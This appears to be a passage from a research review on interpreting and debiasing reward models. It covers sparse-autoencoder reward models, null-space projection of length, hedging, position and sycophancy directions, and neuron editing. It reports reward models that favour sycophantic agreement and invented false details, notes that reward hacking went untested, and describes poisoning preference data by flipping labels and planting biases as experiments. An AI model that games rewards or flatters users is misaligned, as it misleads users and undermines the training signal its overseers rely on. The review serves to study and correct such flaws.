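Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, from an overlapping team, remove the error term by making the features part of the reward model. Their design, SARM, starts with an autoencoder for the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, trained on about a billion tokens of web text. They then discard all layers above the middle one, freeze the encoder, and attach a final layer that gives each feature a weight. The score is

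r = Σ z_i w_i

This split is exact because the score is computed from the features alone. The final weights and the layers below the encoder are trained on 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

Exactness does not guarantee that the features have clear meanings. While the reward model trains, the lower layers can change what activates each feature, and the loss no longer trains the features to reconstruct anything. Zhang and colleagues have GPT-4o label the features after this training, so the labels at least describe the finished model. Many of the labels sound sensible. For example, a feature for harmful advice has a negative weight, and one for ethical considerations has a positive weight. But the examples don't always fit the labels neatly. A feature labelled as derogatory and offensive was also active on a mild joke about tourists in a bar, and one sentence about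 reusable code appears among the examples for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice".

A feature can be easy to interpret and still be spurious. The calculations feature adds to the score whenever it is active, and its label does not distinguish correct calculations from incorrect ones. If both answers contain calculations, the bonus roughly cancels. If only one does, the bonus could raise an answer with a wrong calculation above a correct answer in words. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but the feature's explicit weight makes the possible problem easy to identify and check.

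The largest SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, averaged 73.6% on RewardBench 2. The older Skywork model that Nadaf studied averaged 71.8% with almost twice as many parameters, and GPT-4.1 as a judge averaged 72.3%. Zhang and colleagues call SARM's result the best among the models they compare, but they leave out the newer Skywork model, which scored highest in Malik and colleagues' results at 84.1%. SARM's lead over the older Skywork model is about the size of the margin of error. SARM did better on staying on topic and on questions with several right answers, and worse on factuality and safety.

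The pretrained autoencoder features help, but most of this accuracy doesn't depend on them. The average fell to 68.4% with a randomly initialised encoder of the same size, and it was 71.5% with an autoencoder trained on every token instead of the last token of each sentence. An ordinary reward model cut off at the same layer, with a plain linear layer on top, would be a more telling comparison, but Zhang and colleagues do not include one.

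They also tested whether changing a feature's weight changes scores as intended. They selected the feature most strongly associated with safe answers in one dataset, multiplied its weight w_i by a constant, and scored the answers in RewardBench 2. Scores for the chosen answers to safety prompts rose clearly, while the distribution of all other scores hardly moved. The rise is real evidence of control, since the feature was selected on different data. The stability of the other scores is weaker evidence, because changing w_i cannot affect the score of an answer in which z_i is zero. The "other" group also combined rejected answers to safety prompts with answers to all other prompts, so it could hide a rise among the rejected safety answers, which would cancel some of the benefit.

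*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes that neither SAFER nor SARM tests whether a reward model's preferences stay the same when text is reworded without changing its meaning. Checking this would be a good way to tell whether features represent meaning or particular phrases.

### A small reward model on a frozen language model

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, use features to make reward models cheaper. They leave the language model unchanged and take an autoencoder that other researchers have already trained on it. For each feature, they calculate how often it is active at the last token of preferred answers and how often at the last token of rejected ones. They keep the 128 features with the largest difference in each direction. The inner products of the internal state with these 256 directions are the input to a small network, which outputs the score. Its margin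 loss is

loss = max(0, γ − (s_w − s_l))

where s_w and s_l are the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer. The loss is zero once the preferred answer leads by at least γ. Only about 130,000 parameters need training, compared with 39 to 108 million for the ordinary reward models in the comparison.

With 1,000 training pairs per dataset, SparseRM beat most of these reward models on two safety datasets and all of them on TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. Further tests on Gemma-2-9B suggest that the choice of features explains only a small part of this performance. The table shows percent accuracy for different inputs to the small network.

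| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Projections onto the selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| The whole internal state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions came within 3 points of the selected ones, and the whole state did at least as well. The sparse activations, which are the readable part of an autoencoder, did no better overall than random projections. Liu and colleagues explain that few activations are nonzero for any one answer, so they lose much of the information about preferences. SparseRM's better accuracy comes from projections, which are nonzero for almost every answer. The small network combines these projections nonlinearly, so SparseRM's score isn't a sum of feature contributions like SARM's. The extended version,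 *SparseRM* (2025), labels the ten strongest TruthfulQA features. Four concern whether a statement is correct, and another concerns jokes and pranks.

The case for SparseRM is stronger on the policy's own answers. Liu and colleagues had a policy write pairs of answers, discarded the pairs that the reward model ranked in the opposite order from the one intended, and trained the policy on the rest for up to five rounds. They then measured how often the policy gave a higher probability to the safer of two held-out answers. On SafeRLHF, it did so 78.1% of the time without a reward model, 78.7% with a reward model that used the whole state, and 79.9% with SparseRM. On the other two datasets, SparseRM led the whole-state version by less than 1 point.

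Liu and colleagues conclude that the selected directions are more robust to changes in the distribution of answers. Their evidence is that training answers and the policy's answers had a higher cosine similarity in the 256 projections than in the whole state. But cosine similarities in spaces of such different sizes are hard to compare, and the gains are small enough that confirming them would require repeated training runs. The experiment also does not measure reward hacking, because the policy never maximises SparseRM's score.

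*SteerRM* (2026) notes that both SARM and SparseRM build new reward models instead of correcting existing ones. Neither can directly explain an error in a reward model already in use. To do that, researchers would need an autoencoder trained on that model's own states.

### Why rare concepts tend to get no feature

Like reward models, sparse autoencoders have a long-tail problem because they are trained to minimize an average loss. A feature lowers the reconstruction loss in proportion to how often it is active and how much of the state it explains each time. The dictionary has a limited number of features, so most of them end up representing common concepts.

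In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic gave a rule of thumb based on autoencoders for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. If an autoencoder has N live features, meaning features that are ever active, a concept with a frequency below about 1/N tends to get no feature of its own. A simple model could explain this cut-off. Suppose the most common concept occurs in nearly every text and the nth most common in about 1/n of them, much like the frequencies of words. An autoencoder with room for M concepts then covers the M most common ones, down to a frequency of about 1/M.

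By this rule, SAFER's 16,384 features would capture concepts as rare as about 1 in 16,000 states, or 1 in 8,000 if half the features are dead. Barez and colleagues report that dead features can make up 10–50% of a poorly tuned dictionary, and they mention an activation rate of 0.01% as a possible threshold for calling a feature dead. Under that threshold, a working feature for a concept that occurs once in 20,000 states would count as dead. A common remedy is to restart dead features from badly reconstructed examples, which would overwrite the working feature.

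If a rare concept has no feature of its own, its effect on the score ends up in the error term or is spread over common features. For example, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found invented quotations from officials in answers to questions about events that never happened. An autoencoder might describe such an answer with features for quotations, government and news reports. Splitting the score by feature would then attribute the undeserved points to these three harmless-looking features, and reducing their weights would also lower the scores of accurate news summaries.

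Even if a rare concept has a feature, the usual selection methods are likely to pass over it. A feature in SAFER's dictionary is active on average in 64 of 16,384 states, or 1 in 256. A feature for a concept at the cut-off would be 64 times rarer. If it is as strong as the others when active and occurs only in chosen answers, h⁺ is C/64, h⁻ is zero, and

s = (1/64) / (1/64 + 1) = 1/65 ≈ 0.015

The highest-ranked feature scored 0.59. A perfect but rare indicator of the preferred answer would thus rank far below a common but unreliable one. SparseRM's selection also favors common features. A feature active in 1% of preferred answers and no rejected ones has a difference of 0.01, while one active in 50% of preferred answers and 45% of rejected ones has a difference of 0.05.

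The constant C suppresses real rare features, but dropping it would let in false discoveries. If a feature is active in only five answers, all five are chosen answers by chance 1 time in 32. Among 1,000 such features, about 31 would look like perfect indicators of a good answer.

### What larger dictionaries and better data can do

A larger dictionary lowers the cut-off but creates other problems. Barez and colleagues describe *feature splitting*, in which one feature of a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. The new features can separate two meanings of "bank" or detect particular words. In *feature absorption*, a general feature stays inactive on some relevant inputs because a more specific feature includes part of its direction. For example, a feature for words that start with S may be inactive on "short" because "short" has its own feature. A refusal feature in a reward model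 could similarly be inactive on one unusual kind of refusal, and researchers looking for such exceptions would miss it if they relied on that feature.

Rare features are also the least reproducible. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of an autoencoder's features reappear when researchers repeat the training with a different random seed. Frequent features with clear meanings tend to return, while rare ones vary much more. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) links this to the size of the dictionary relative to the data, and finds that the correlation between frequency and reproducibility grows stronger as the dictionary expands. The number of active features, k, also matters. If k is below the true number of features in a state, the autoencoder merges or ignores some of them, and if k is above it, near-duplicates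 can appear. Researchers who find a rare feature behind a reward model's error should therefore check that it reappears in a second training run of the autoencoder.

Standard evaluations may not reveal these problems. Barez and colleagues caution that better reconstruction at the same sparsity does not reliably improve results in later use. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared features of image models with concepts that people had marked in the images. It matched one feature to a rare concept, birds with purple underparts, but none of the four images retrieved for that feature showed such a bird. The evaluation also subtracts the score of an untrained autoencoder, because larger dictionaries inflate the raw match between features and concepts. In a smaller version of SARM, the RewardBench 2 average stayed between 62.5% and 63.9%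 as the dictionary varied from 8 to 32 times the size of the state, but this average is weak evidence of how well each dictionary covers rare concepts.

Training autoencoders on more suitable data is a more promising approach. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposed specialised autoencoders because ordinary ones represent rare concepts poorly. If a concept occurs in 1 of 100,000 ordinary texts but in 1 of 100 texts from a selected collection, even a small dictionary trained on that collection can include it. SAFER's second training stage applies a similar idea to safety. Swapping the labels of 0.5% of the pairs, chosen using the autoencoder, lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy to 83.1% when the autoencoder had gone through this stage, but only to 91.1% when it had been trained only on web text.

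This approach requires a collection of the right rare texts, which makes it harder to find things nobody thought to look for, the main attraction of sparse autoencoders. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues for that use in its title, and Barez and colleagues recommend supervised methods such as probes when the concept is already known. Verhoeven and colleagues' memorised pairs might help, since they are often unusual and can be found without first describing them. An autoencoder trained on many such pairs could show what they have in common.

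Nobody appears to have measured how rare a concept can be in a reward model's training data before a sparse autoencoder no longer has a feature for it. Researchers could train reward models on preference data with a planted bias, such as preferring answers that mention a certain river, in 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of the pairs. After checking that each model had learned the bias, they would look for the lowest rate at which the autoencoder still has a feature for the river.

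## Which biases can be removed by deleting a direction?

Researchers who know which bias they are looking for don't need a dictionary of features. They can write pairs of texts with and without the relevant property, compute the direction that separates them, and delete that direction from the reward model's final state. Fein and colleagues tried this on five reward models. It worked well for length and hedging, reduced the effect of the order of answer options mainly in the oldest model, and failed for agreement with the user.

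Three of the models come from Skywork's second series. One is built on Llama with 8 billion parameters, and the other two on Qwen with 8 billion and 0.6 billion. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), is also built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The fifth is an OpenAssistant reward model from 2023, built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model.

### How the deletion works

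The direction is a *difference-of-means probe*, built in essentially the same way as Nadaf's concept directions. If μ₊ is the average final state for texts with the property and μ₋ the average for texts without it, the probe is

p = (μ₊ − μ₋) / |μ₊ − μ₋|

*Null-space projection* then removes the part of a state h that lies along p:

h_null = h − α(p·h)p

At α = 1, projection removes the state's entire component along p. For example, suppose the state has two numbers, h = (3, 4), the reward direction is w = (0.5, 1), the probe is p = (1, 0) and b = 0. The score is 0.5·3 + 1·4 = 5.5. Projection turns the state into (0, 4), which removes the 1.5 points the property had been adding and lowers the score to 4.

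Before deleting several directions, Fein and colleagues make them perpendicular to one another, because otherwise the projection would subtract any shared part more than once.

In a reward model with a scalar head, only the scoring layer follows the projection, so at α = 1 the new score is

r_null = w·h − (w·p)(p·h) + b = (w − (w·p)p)·h + b

The repair is therefore equivalent to replacing the weights in the last layer. In the example, the weights change from (0.5, 1) to (0, 1). This takes very little compute, but the network still computes the same final state for each answer, so the repair can't use any distinction missing from that state.

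Full deletion also guarantees that the two groups of texts used to build the probe get the same average score, because μ₊ and μ₋ differ only along p and so coincide after the projection. *LEACE* (2023), which studies how to erase concepts from a network's states, proves that once the group averages coincide, no linear predictor can identify the group better than one that ignores the state. The theorem holds for the usual convex training losses and for any property with two groups of texts, however abstract. But the scores within each pair can still differ, and the averages may differ on new texts.

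### Length

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model attempt school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset 100 times each. They kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. Padding should not change how often a reward model without a length bias prefers the correct solution to the incorrect one. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the correct solution was preferred, before and after deleting a direction that separates padded from concise correct solutions.

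| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Padded, before | Padded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa gives longer solutions higher scores. Its scores don't separate correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, and its 83.7% accuracy on padded solutions came from the padding. The four newer models give padded solutions lower scores, which reduces the models' accuracy by 7.5 to 25 points. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected. Deleting the length direction restored most of the lost accuracy in three of the newer models without lowering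 accuracy on concise solutions. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

Whether a model favours or penalises length depends on the data, however. On RewardBench 2, scores rose with length in all five models, including the four that penalised padded mathematics. Deleting the GSM8K direction almost eliminated this correlation in DeBERTa (from 0.61 to 0.07) but raised it in AllenAI-Llama-8B (from 0.37 to 0.44). Fein and colleagues interpret the rise as the intended correction of a penalty on length. It could equally mean that a direction learned from padded mathematics doesn't capture the role of length in other data. Longer answers on RewardBench 2 may also be better, so the correlation alone doesn't show which interpretation is right.

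### Hedging and stated confidence

Each hedging pair contained the same answer in two forms, "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X." Fein and colleagues argue that a capable reward model should score a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer.

When the correct answer contained a hedge and the wrong one did not, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five reward models, ranging from 9.4 in DeBERTa to 30.6 in the smallest Skywork model. Deleting the hedging direction reduced this penalty to between −3.6 and 1.8 points.

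The deletion also revealed some knowledge that the bias had hidden. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B originally preferred the direct form of the correct answer almost always, both on questions it could answer (99.7%) and on questions it got wrong (98.6%). After deletion, it preferred the direct form on 65.4% and 33.7% of these questions, respectively, so its preference for confident wording now depended on whether it knew the answer. But it also preferred a needless hedge on about a third of the questions it could answer, and these are new errors by Fein and colleagues' ranking.

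In a related test, each answer ended with a stated confidence of low, medium or high. For each question, the researchers recorded which level the reward model scored highest when attached to the correct answer, and correlated that level with whether the model had picked the correct answer. A higher correlation means better calibration. They then deleted the directions for the confidence levels, varying the strength of the deletion.

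| Reward model | No deletion | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full deletion doubled the correlation in Skywork-Qwen-8B but reduced it by more than half in the two Llama-based models, which started out better calibrated. In those models, the confidence directions presumably carried real information about correctness as well as bias. At α = 1.5, the projection reverses the component at half its original size, and calibration nearly vanished in all three Skywork models. No single strength suits every model, so a developer would have to choose α using separate questions with known answers.

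### The order of the options

Reward models can also favour an answer because of its place in a list. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D and report that accuracy varied by 2 to 28%. The effect was largest in DeBERTa, which favoured the last option, whereas the newer models tended to favour the first. The bias also appeared when the options were listed in ordinary sentences. On GSM8K questions written this way, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last.

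Deletion reduced position bias most in DeBERTa, where the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions on multiple-choice GSM8K questions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points. The changes were small in the newer models: from 10.8 to 7.9 in AllenAI-Llama-8B, from 17.2 to 16.0 in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, and from 7.6 to 7.7 in Skywork-Llama-8B. A constant bonus for one position should mostly disappear when the averages are equal, so the bias that remains in these models probably varies from question to question. This makes position a doubtful example of a bias that deletion can fix.

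### Effects on other judgements

Deleting the length, position and hedging directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues call the repaired models non-inferior, which here means that any loss was reliably smaller than 5 points. This margin is generous, since by their own estimate the five best models on the leaderboard span about 5 points. The average also includes DeBERTa, whose accuracy of 26.4% was already close to guessing and could not fall much further. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points.

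Deletion can also change the size of the scores, which ranking accuracy does not measure. In one Skywork model, deleting the hedging direction shrank the average gap between chosen and rejected answers from 20.2 to 5.2 points. If all gaps shrank in the same proportion, the effect would be the same as increasing β almost fourfold.

Fein and colleagues came closest to optimisation with best-of-N selection. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model chose one answer with the length direction deleted and one with it intact. Because the reward model only compares answers to the same prompt, the relevant correlation between score and length is the one *within* each prompt. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, the average size of this correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In comparisons adjusted for length, the repaired model's choices beat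 the original's more than half the time for four of the five reward models, but only 46.2% of the time for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

On GSM8K, the within-prompt length correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the average accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. No other model changed by more than 0.2 points. The newer models had hardly any within-prompt length correlation to remove on these problems.

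Fein and colleagues tested repaired reward models with best-of-64 selection but did not train a policy against one. Best-of-64 selection can only choose among answers that an unoptimised model already writes, while a trained policy could learn to write answers that exploit any remaining bias. Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias can shift optimisation onto another.

### Agreement with the user

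The sycophancy test adds the sentence "I think the answer is X" to a question and checks whether the reward model then gives X the highest score. For each model, Fein and colleagues used only questions it answered correctly without the suggestion. When the suggested answer was wrong, the models gave it the highest score in 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases. The rate for AllenAI-Llama-8B was 58%.

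Not all of these changes are deference to the user. When the user suggested the *correct* answer, DeBERTa picked it only 60% of the time, even though it had already chosen that answer on its own. Its choices evidently change when almost anything is added to the prompt. AllenAI-Llama-8B picked the correct answer in 99.6% of such cases, so its 58% is much better evidence of sycophancy.

Fein and colleagues then deleted a direction that separates agreeing with the user's suggestion from disagreeing. The table shows how often AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted wrong suggestions on questions it could answer without help, and right suggestions on questions it could not. PlausibleQA contains factual questions with plausible wrong options. BigBench is a mixed collection of tasks.

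| Dataset | Wrong accepted, before | Wrong accepted, after | Right accepted, before | Right accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 27.6% |
| MMLU | 50.0% | 36.2% | 82.6% | 37.2% |
| PlausibleQA | 26.5% | 23.2% | 70.1% | 27.5% |
| BigBench | 55.4% | 52.4% | 78.0% | 19.6% |

The model's acceptance of right suggestions fell sharply on all four datasets, while its acceptance of wrong ones fell only modestly on three and rose on GSM8K. The GSM8K result suggests that the deletion damaged the model's judgement of mathematical answers, because a model that ignored the user would accept fewer suggestions of both kinds. Skywork-Qwen-8B did better. On BigBench, its acceptance of wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but its acceptance of right ones also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

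Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement shares a direction with useful signals. A simpler reason may also contribute. In both halves of the table, the user contradicts the answer that the reward model would have chosen alone. To accept only the right suggestions, the model would need some information about when its own choice is unreliable. If it has none, no change to its last layer can separate the two cases, and giving the user's opinion less weight will inevitably lose some useful agreement.

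Language models do appear to represent agreement with true claims differently from agreement with false ones when they know the answer. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, computed a difference-of-means direction for each kind of agreement, using only questions that the model could answer. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two directions were nearly identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99, but the cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. Adding the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, but changed no other measured behaviour by more than about 1 point.

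From layer 30 onward, the two directions partly realigned. Fein and colleagues probed only the final layer, so they may have looked where the distinction is hardest to find. Deleting a direction in a middle layer of a reward model might separate the two kinds of agreement better, but later layers could restore what it removed.

An alternative is to penalise sycophancy instead of deleting it. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on a reward model's activations to produce a sycophancy score S, and subtracted it from the reward R:

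new reward = R − λS

Deletion is the special case in which S = p·h and λ = w·p, so it removes exactly what the reward model adds along the probe. A penalty with a larger λ can make sycophancy lower the reward. Papadatos and Freedman set λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward across answers to the same prompt.

They then asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, with the user claiming to like or dislike each one. They used UltraRM, an open reward model, to select the best of up to 32 answers. Selecting from more answers made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion under the original reward and less under the new one. They did not measure whether the selected feedback was otherwise as good, and they leave the trade-off with performance to future work. The penalty may therefore have the same kind of side effect as deletion.

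### Why overlap defeats projection

In the example with h = (3, 4), the probe pointed exactly along the first number. Suppose that this number represents length and the second represents quality, and that the long texts used to build the probe were also better on average. The probe then points partly towards quality, for example p = (0.8, 0.6). Since w·p = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, the new weights are

(0.5, 1) − 1·(0.8, 0.6) = (−0.3, 0.4)

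The weight on quality has fallen from 1 to 0.4. Length, which used to add 0.5 points per unit, now subtracts 0.3, so the deletion has reversed the bias instead of removing it. The score of (3, 4) falls from 5.5 to 0.7.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove a related result for probes trained as classifiers. Even when the unwanted concept's own features identify it perfectly, the probe can also use main-task features that correlate with it. Projecting out the probe's direction then mixes or removes those useful features, and further rounds of projection can't undo this. In their experiments with text classifiers, repeated projection removed more useful information as the correlation between the concept and the task grew, until the classifiers did no better than chance.

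Well-matched pairs reduce this problem. In the hedging pairs, the question and answer stay the same, so differences in correctness can't enter the probe. The GSM8K length pairs likewise compare two correct solutions. Fein and colleagues built the AlpacaEval probe without such a control, using the two longest and two shortest of 64 sampled answers to each prompt. If the longer answers were also more complete, the probe partly measured quality. This could explain why AllenAI-Llama-8B did worse after the repair, though the other four models improved with probes built in the same way.

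*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proposes SPLICE, a projection that removes a concept while leaving unchanged the covariance between the network's states and a chosen task label. With quality as the label, it might protect some of what ordinary projection destroys. It can't both remove the concept and preserve the covariance if the concept and the label lie along the same direction. Like ordinary projection, it also makes the group averages equal, so long and short answers would get the same average score even if long answers really are better on average. Nobody appears to have tested SPLICE on a reward model.

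### Sensitivity to a language model's style

To measure how far the reward models favour the styles of particular language models, Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each answer y to a prompt x was under a language model m, adjusted for the answer's length in bytes:

s_m = log P_m(y|x) / bytes(y)

They subtracted the median of the same quantity across nine other language models, which removes much of the effect of text being likely under every model. They then correlated the result with the reward for 4,800 answers. The average size of the correlation was only 0.08 to 0.12, depending on the reward model, but some styles correlated more strongly. Text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored higher in all five reward models, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Even the largest accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the ranking of scores (0.37² ≈ 0.14).

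These correlations don't establish a bias, because answers typical of a stronger model may also be better, and the test did not hold quality constant. But quality alone can't account for some of the differences between reward models. On the same answers, text typical of the smaller Llama 2 model correlated at −0.21 with Skywork-Llama-8B's scores and +0.16 with DeBERTa's. Fein and colleagues argue that a single direction can't correct style bias because style is entangled with content and varies between prompts, but they don't report trying to repair the scores by deleting a direction.

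### Are there two classes of bias?

Fein and colleagues divide these biases into low-complexity ones (length, hedging and position), which respond to linear deletion, and high-complexity ones (sycophancy and style), which resist it. To support this division, they trained linear classifiers on the final states, removed the direction each classifier used, and trained again. The table gives the range of AUC across the five models. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random example with the property above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

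| Bias | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

This only weakly supports dividing the biases into two classes. Detection of style fell to near chance after one deletion, as it did for the low-complexity biases, and in the worst case style remained less detectable than length. Before deletion, position was no easier to detect than style in two of the five models. The sycophancy row isn't comparable to rows such as hedging, because it compares agreement with wrong suggestions to agreement with right ones, while the hedging row compares texts with and without a hedge. A matching test would compare agreement with disagreement, and the theorem from *LEACE* implies that deleting the difference of means would equalise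 those groups too, at least on the texts that define them.

A better predictor of success may be how the property *should* affect the score. Deletion applies the same correction in every case, so it suits properties that should have no effect and does less well when the right effect depends on the case. Padding a correct solution should not make it lose to an incorrect one, so removing the average effect of padding is a reasonable goal. Hedging should lower the score of a correct answer and raise that of a wrong one, and deletion gave mixed results for hedging. Agreement with the user should raise the score only when the user is right. This interpretation is compatible with how Fein and colleagues describe their division, which is as a practical guide to which biases a linear repair can fix, not a claim about how the network represents them.

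The same reasoning applies to rarer errors. For example, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that a Skywork model rewards false details about invented events. A probe built from pairs of detailed and vague answers would mostly capture specificity, and deleting its direction would also lower the reward for accurate details. Each pair would instead have to contrast a false detail with a true one of the same kind. If the reward model's final state doesn't distinguish the two, the probe will find no useful direction to delete, and the model will need new training data or access to a source of facts.

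## Does silencing neurons or sparse features correct the scores?

Projecting out a direction removes it from the final state of every answer, so any useful information along that direction is lost with the bias. Editing individual neurons or sparse-autoencoder features in earlier layers might do less damage. Researchers hold the selected units at fixed values and let the rest of the network recompute the score. Two groups have tried this on reward models, with modest gains and little evidence that the units they silenced had caused the errors. A third group obtained larger effects by steering the scores of language-model judges, though part of that effect may come from a general tendency of the steering directions to lower scores.

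### Replacing neurons with their medians

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edited two reward models, GRM with 2 billion parameters and FsfairX with 7 billion. They targeted five properties of an answer: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of its words that also appear in the prompt.

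They first ran each reward model on 500 examples from RewardBench and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token, including units in both the attention sublayers and the MLPs. For each property, they selected the k neurons with the highest rank correlation with it and the k with the lowest. They used an automated search to try 100 combinations of k on the same 500 examples. This gave at most 21,500 neurons in GRM (1.7% of the total) and 1,900 in FsfairX (0.085%).

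When the edited model scores an answer, each selected neuron outputs its median over the 500 examples, whatever the text. If m* stands for these medians, the reward model compares two answers by

r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)

In causal inference, this quantity is called a controlled direct effect. Here, it is the effect of the text on the score through everything except the selected neurons. A difference in length can no longer affect the score through those neurons, but it can still affect it through others.

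The table gives percentage accuracy on the rest of RewardBench. The length penalty subtracts 0.001 points per character. The length regression estimates how scores depend on length and subtracts the estimated effect.

| Reward model and correction | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 89.94 | 89.34 | 88.96 |
| GRM, length penalty | 88.14 | 90.99 | 89.13 |
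| GRM, length regression | 90.62 | 88.35 | 88.71 |
| GRM, medians | 90.17 | 89.42 | 89.13 |
| FsfairX, none | 95.14 | 77.93 | 86.68 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 93.45 | 85.12 | 89.67 |
| FsfairX, length regression | 93.45 | 85.95 | 90.08 |
| FsfairX, medians | 95.25 | 78.02 | 86.80 |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that the medians improved accuracy on both kinds of pair, while the simpler corrections gained on one kind and lost on the other. But the improvements are tiny, and the edit to FsfairX avoided a trade-off mainly by changing very little. The FsfairX percentages for shorter answers match 943 correct pairs out of 1,210 before the edit and 944 after it. The length penalty gained about 87 pairs of this kind and lost about 15 of the other.

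Results were mixed on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of the answers. On its hard pairs, where the better answer has the plainer style, GRM's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% and FsfairX's fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. The length penalty raised their accuracy on these pairs to 51.3% and 59.6%, respectively, but lowered it by 3 to 6 points on the easy pairs.

The paper's opening example also involves a very small change. FsfairX gave −3.0312 to a well-formatted but false explanation of autumn leaves and −3.0468 to a plain, correct one, and the edit reversed their order. The reward model had originally scored the two answers almost equally. The gap was about 0.016 points, the smallest that a common 16-bit number format can represent between scores of that size.

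### From edited scores to a trained policy

Shinoda and colleagues also used the edited reward models to label training data. For each of 60,000 prompts, a reward model scored five answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a preference pair. They then trained policies on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without using the reward model again. The policy can pick up biases from the labels, but DPO is a milder test than PPO or GRPO because it never rewards the policy for finding new answers that the edited model overrates.

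The table shows results before and after the edit. AlpacaEval win rates are percentages against GPT-4 Turbo, and MT-Bench scores are GPT-4o's ratings out of 10.

| Policy | Labels from | Length-adjusted win rate | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GRM | 37.5 → 41.9 | 47.5 → 50.1 | 7.45 → 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | FsfairX | 37.8 → 39.5 | 49.7 → 51.2 | 7.64 → 7.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | GRM | 58.8 → 59.2 | 57.2 → 56.6 | 8.01 → 7.89 |
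| Gemma 2 9B | FsfairX | 55.3 → 57.8 | 58.6 → 60.5 | 8.07 → 8.15 |

Most of the figures rose, and the results are comparable to those with labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The length penalty gave a higher length-adjusted win rate in all four settings but a lower plain win rate, which Shinoda and colleagues take as a sign that the penalty is too strong.

Less biased labels could explain why the policies improved with GRM. The edit reduced the share of pairs in which GRM's preferred answer was the longer one from 54.9% to 51.7%, and the share in which it had more exclamation marks from 67.6% to 61.9%. But less biased labels can't explain the improvement with FsfairX, because its labels were as biased as before. The share of longer preferred answers went from 63.2% to 63.4%, and the preferences for exclamation marks and bold text grew by about 1 point each.

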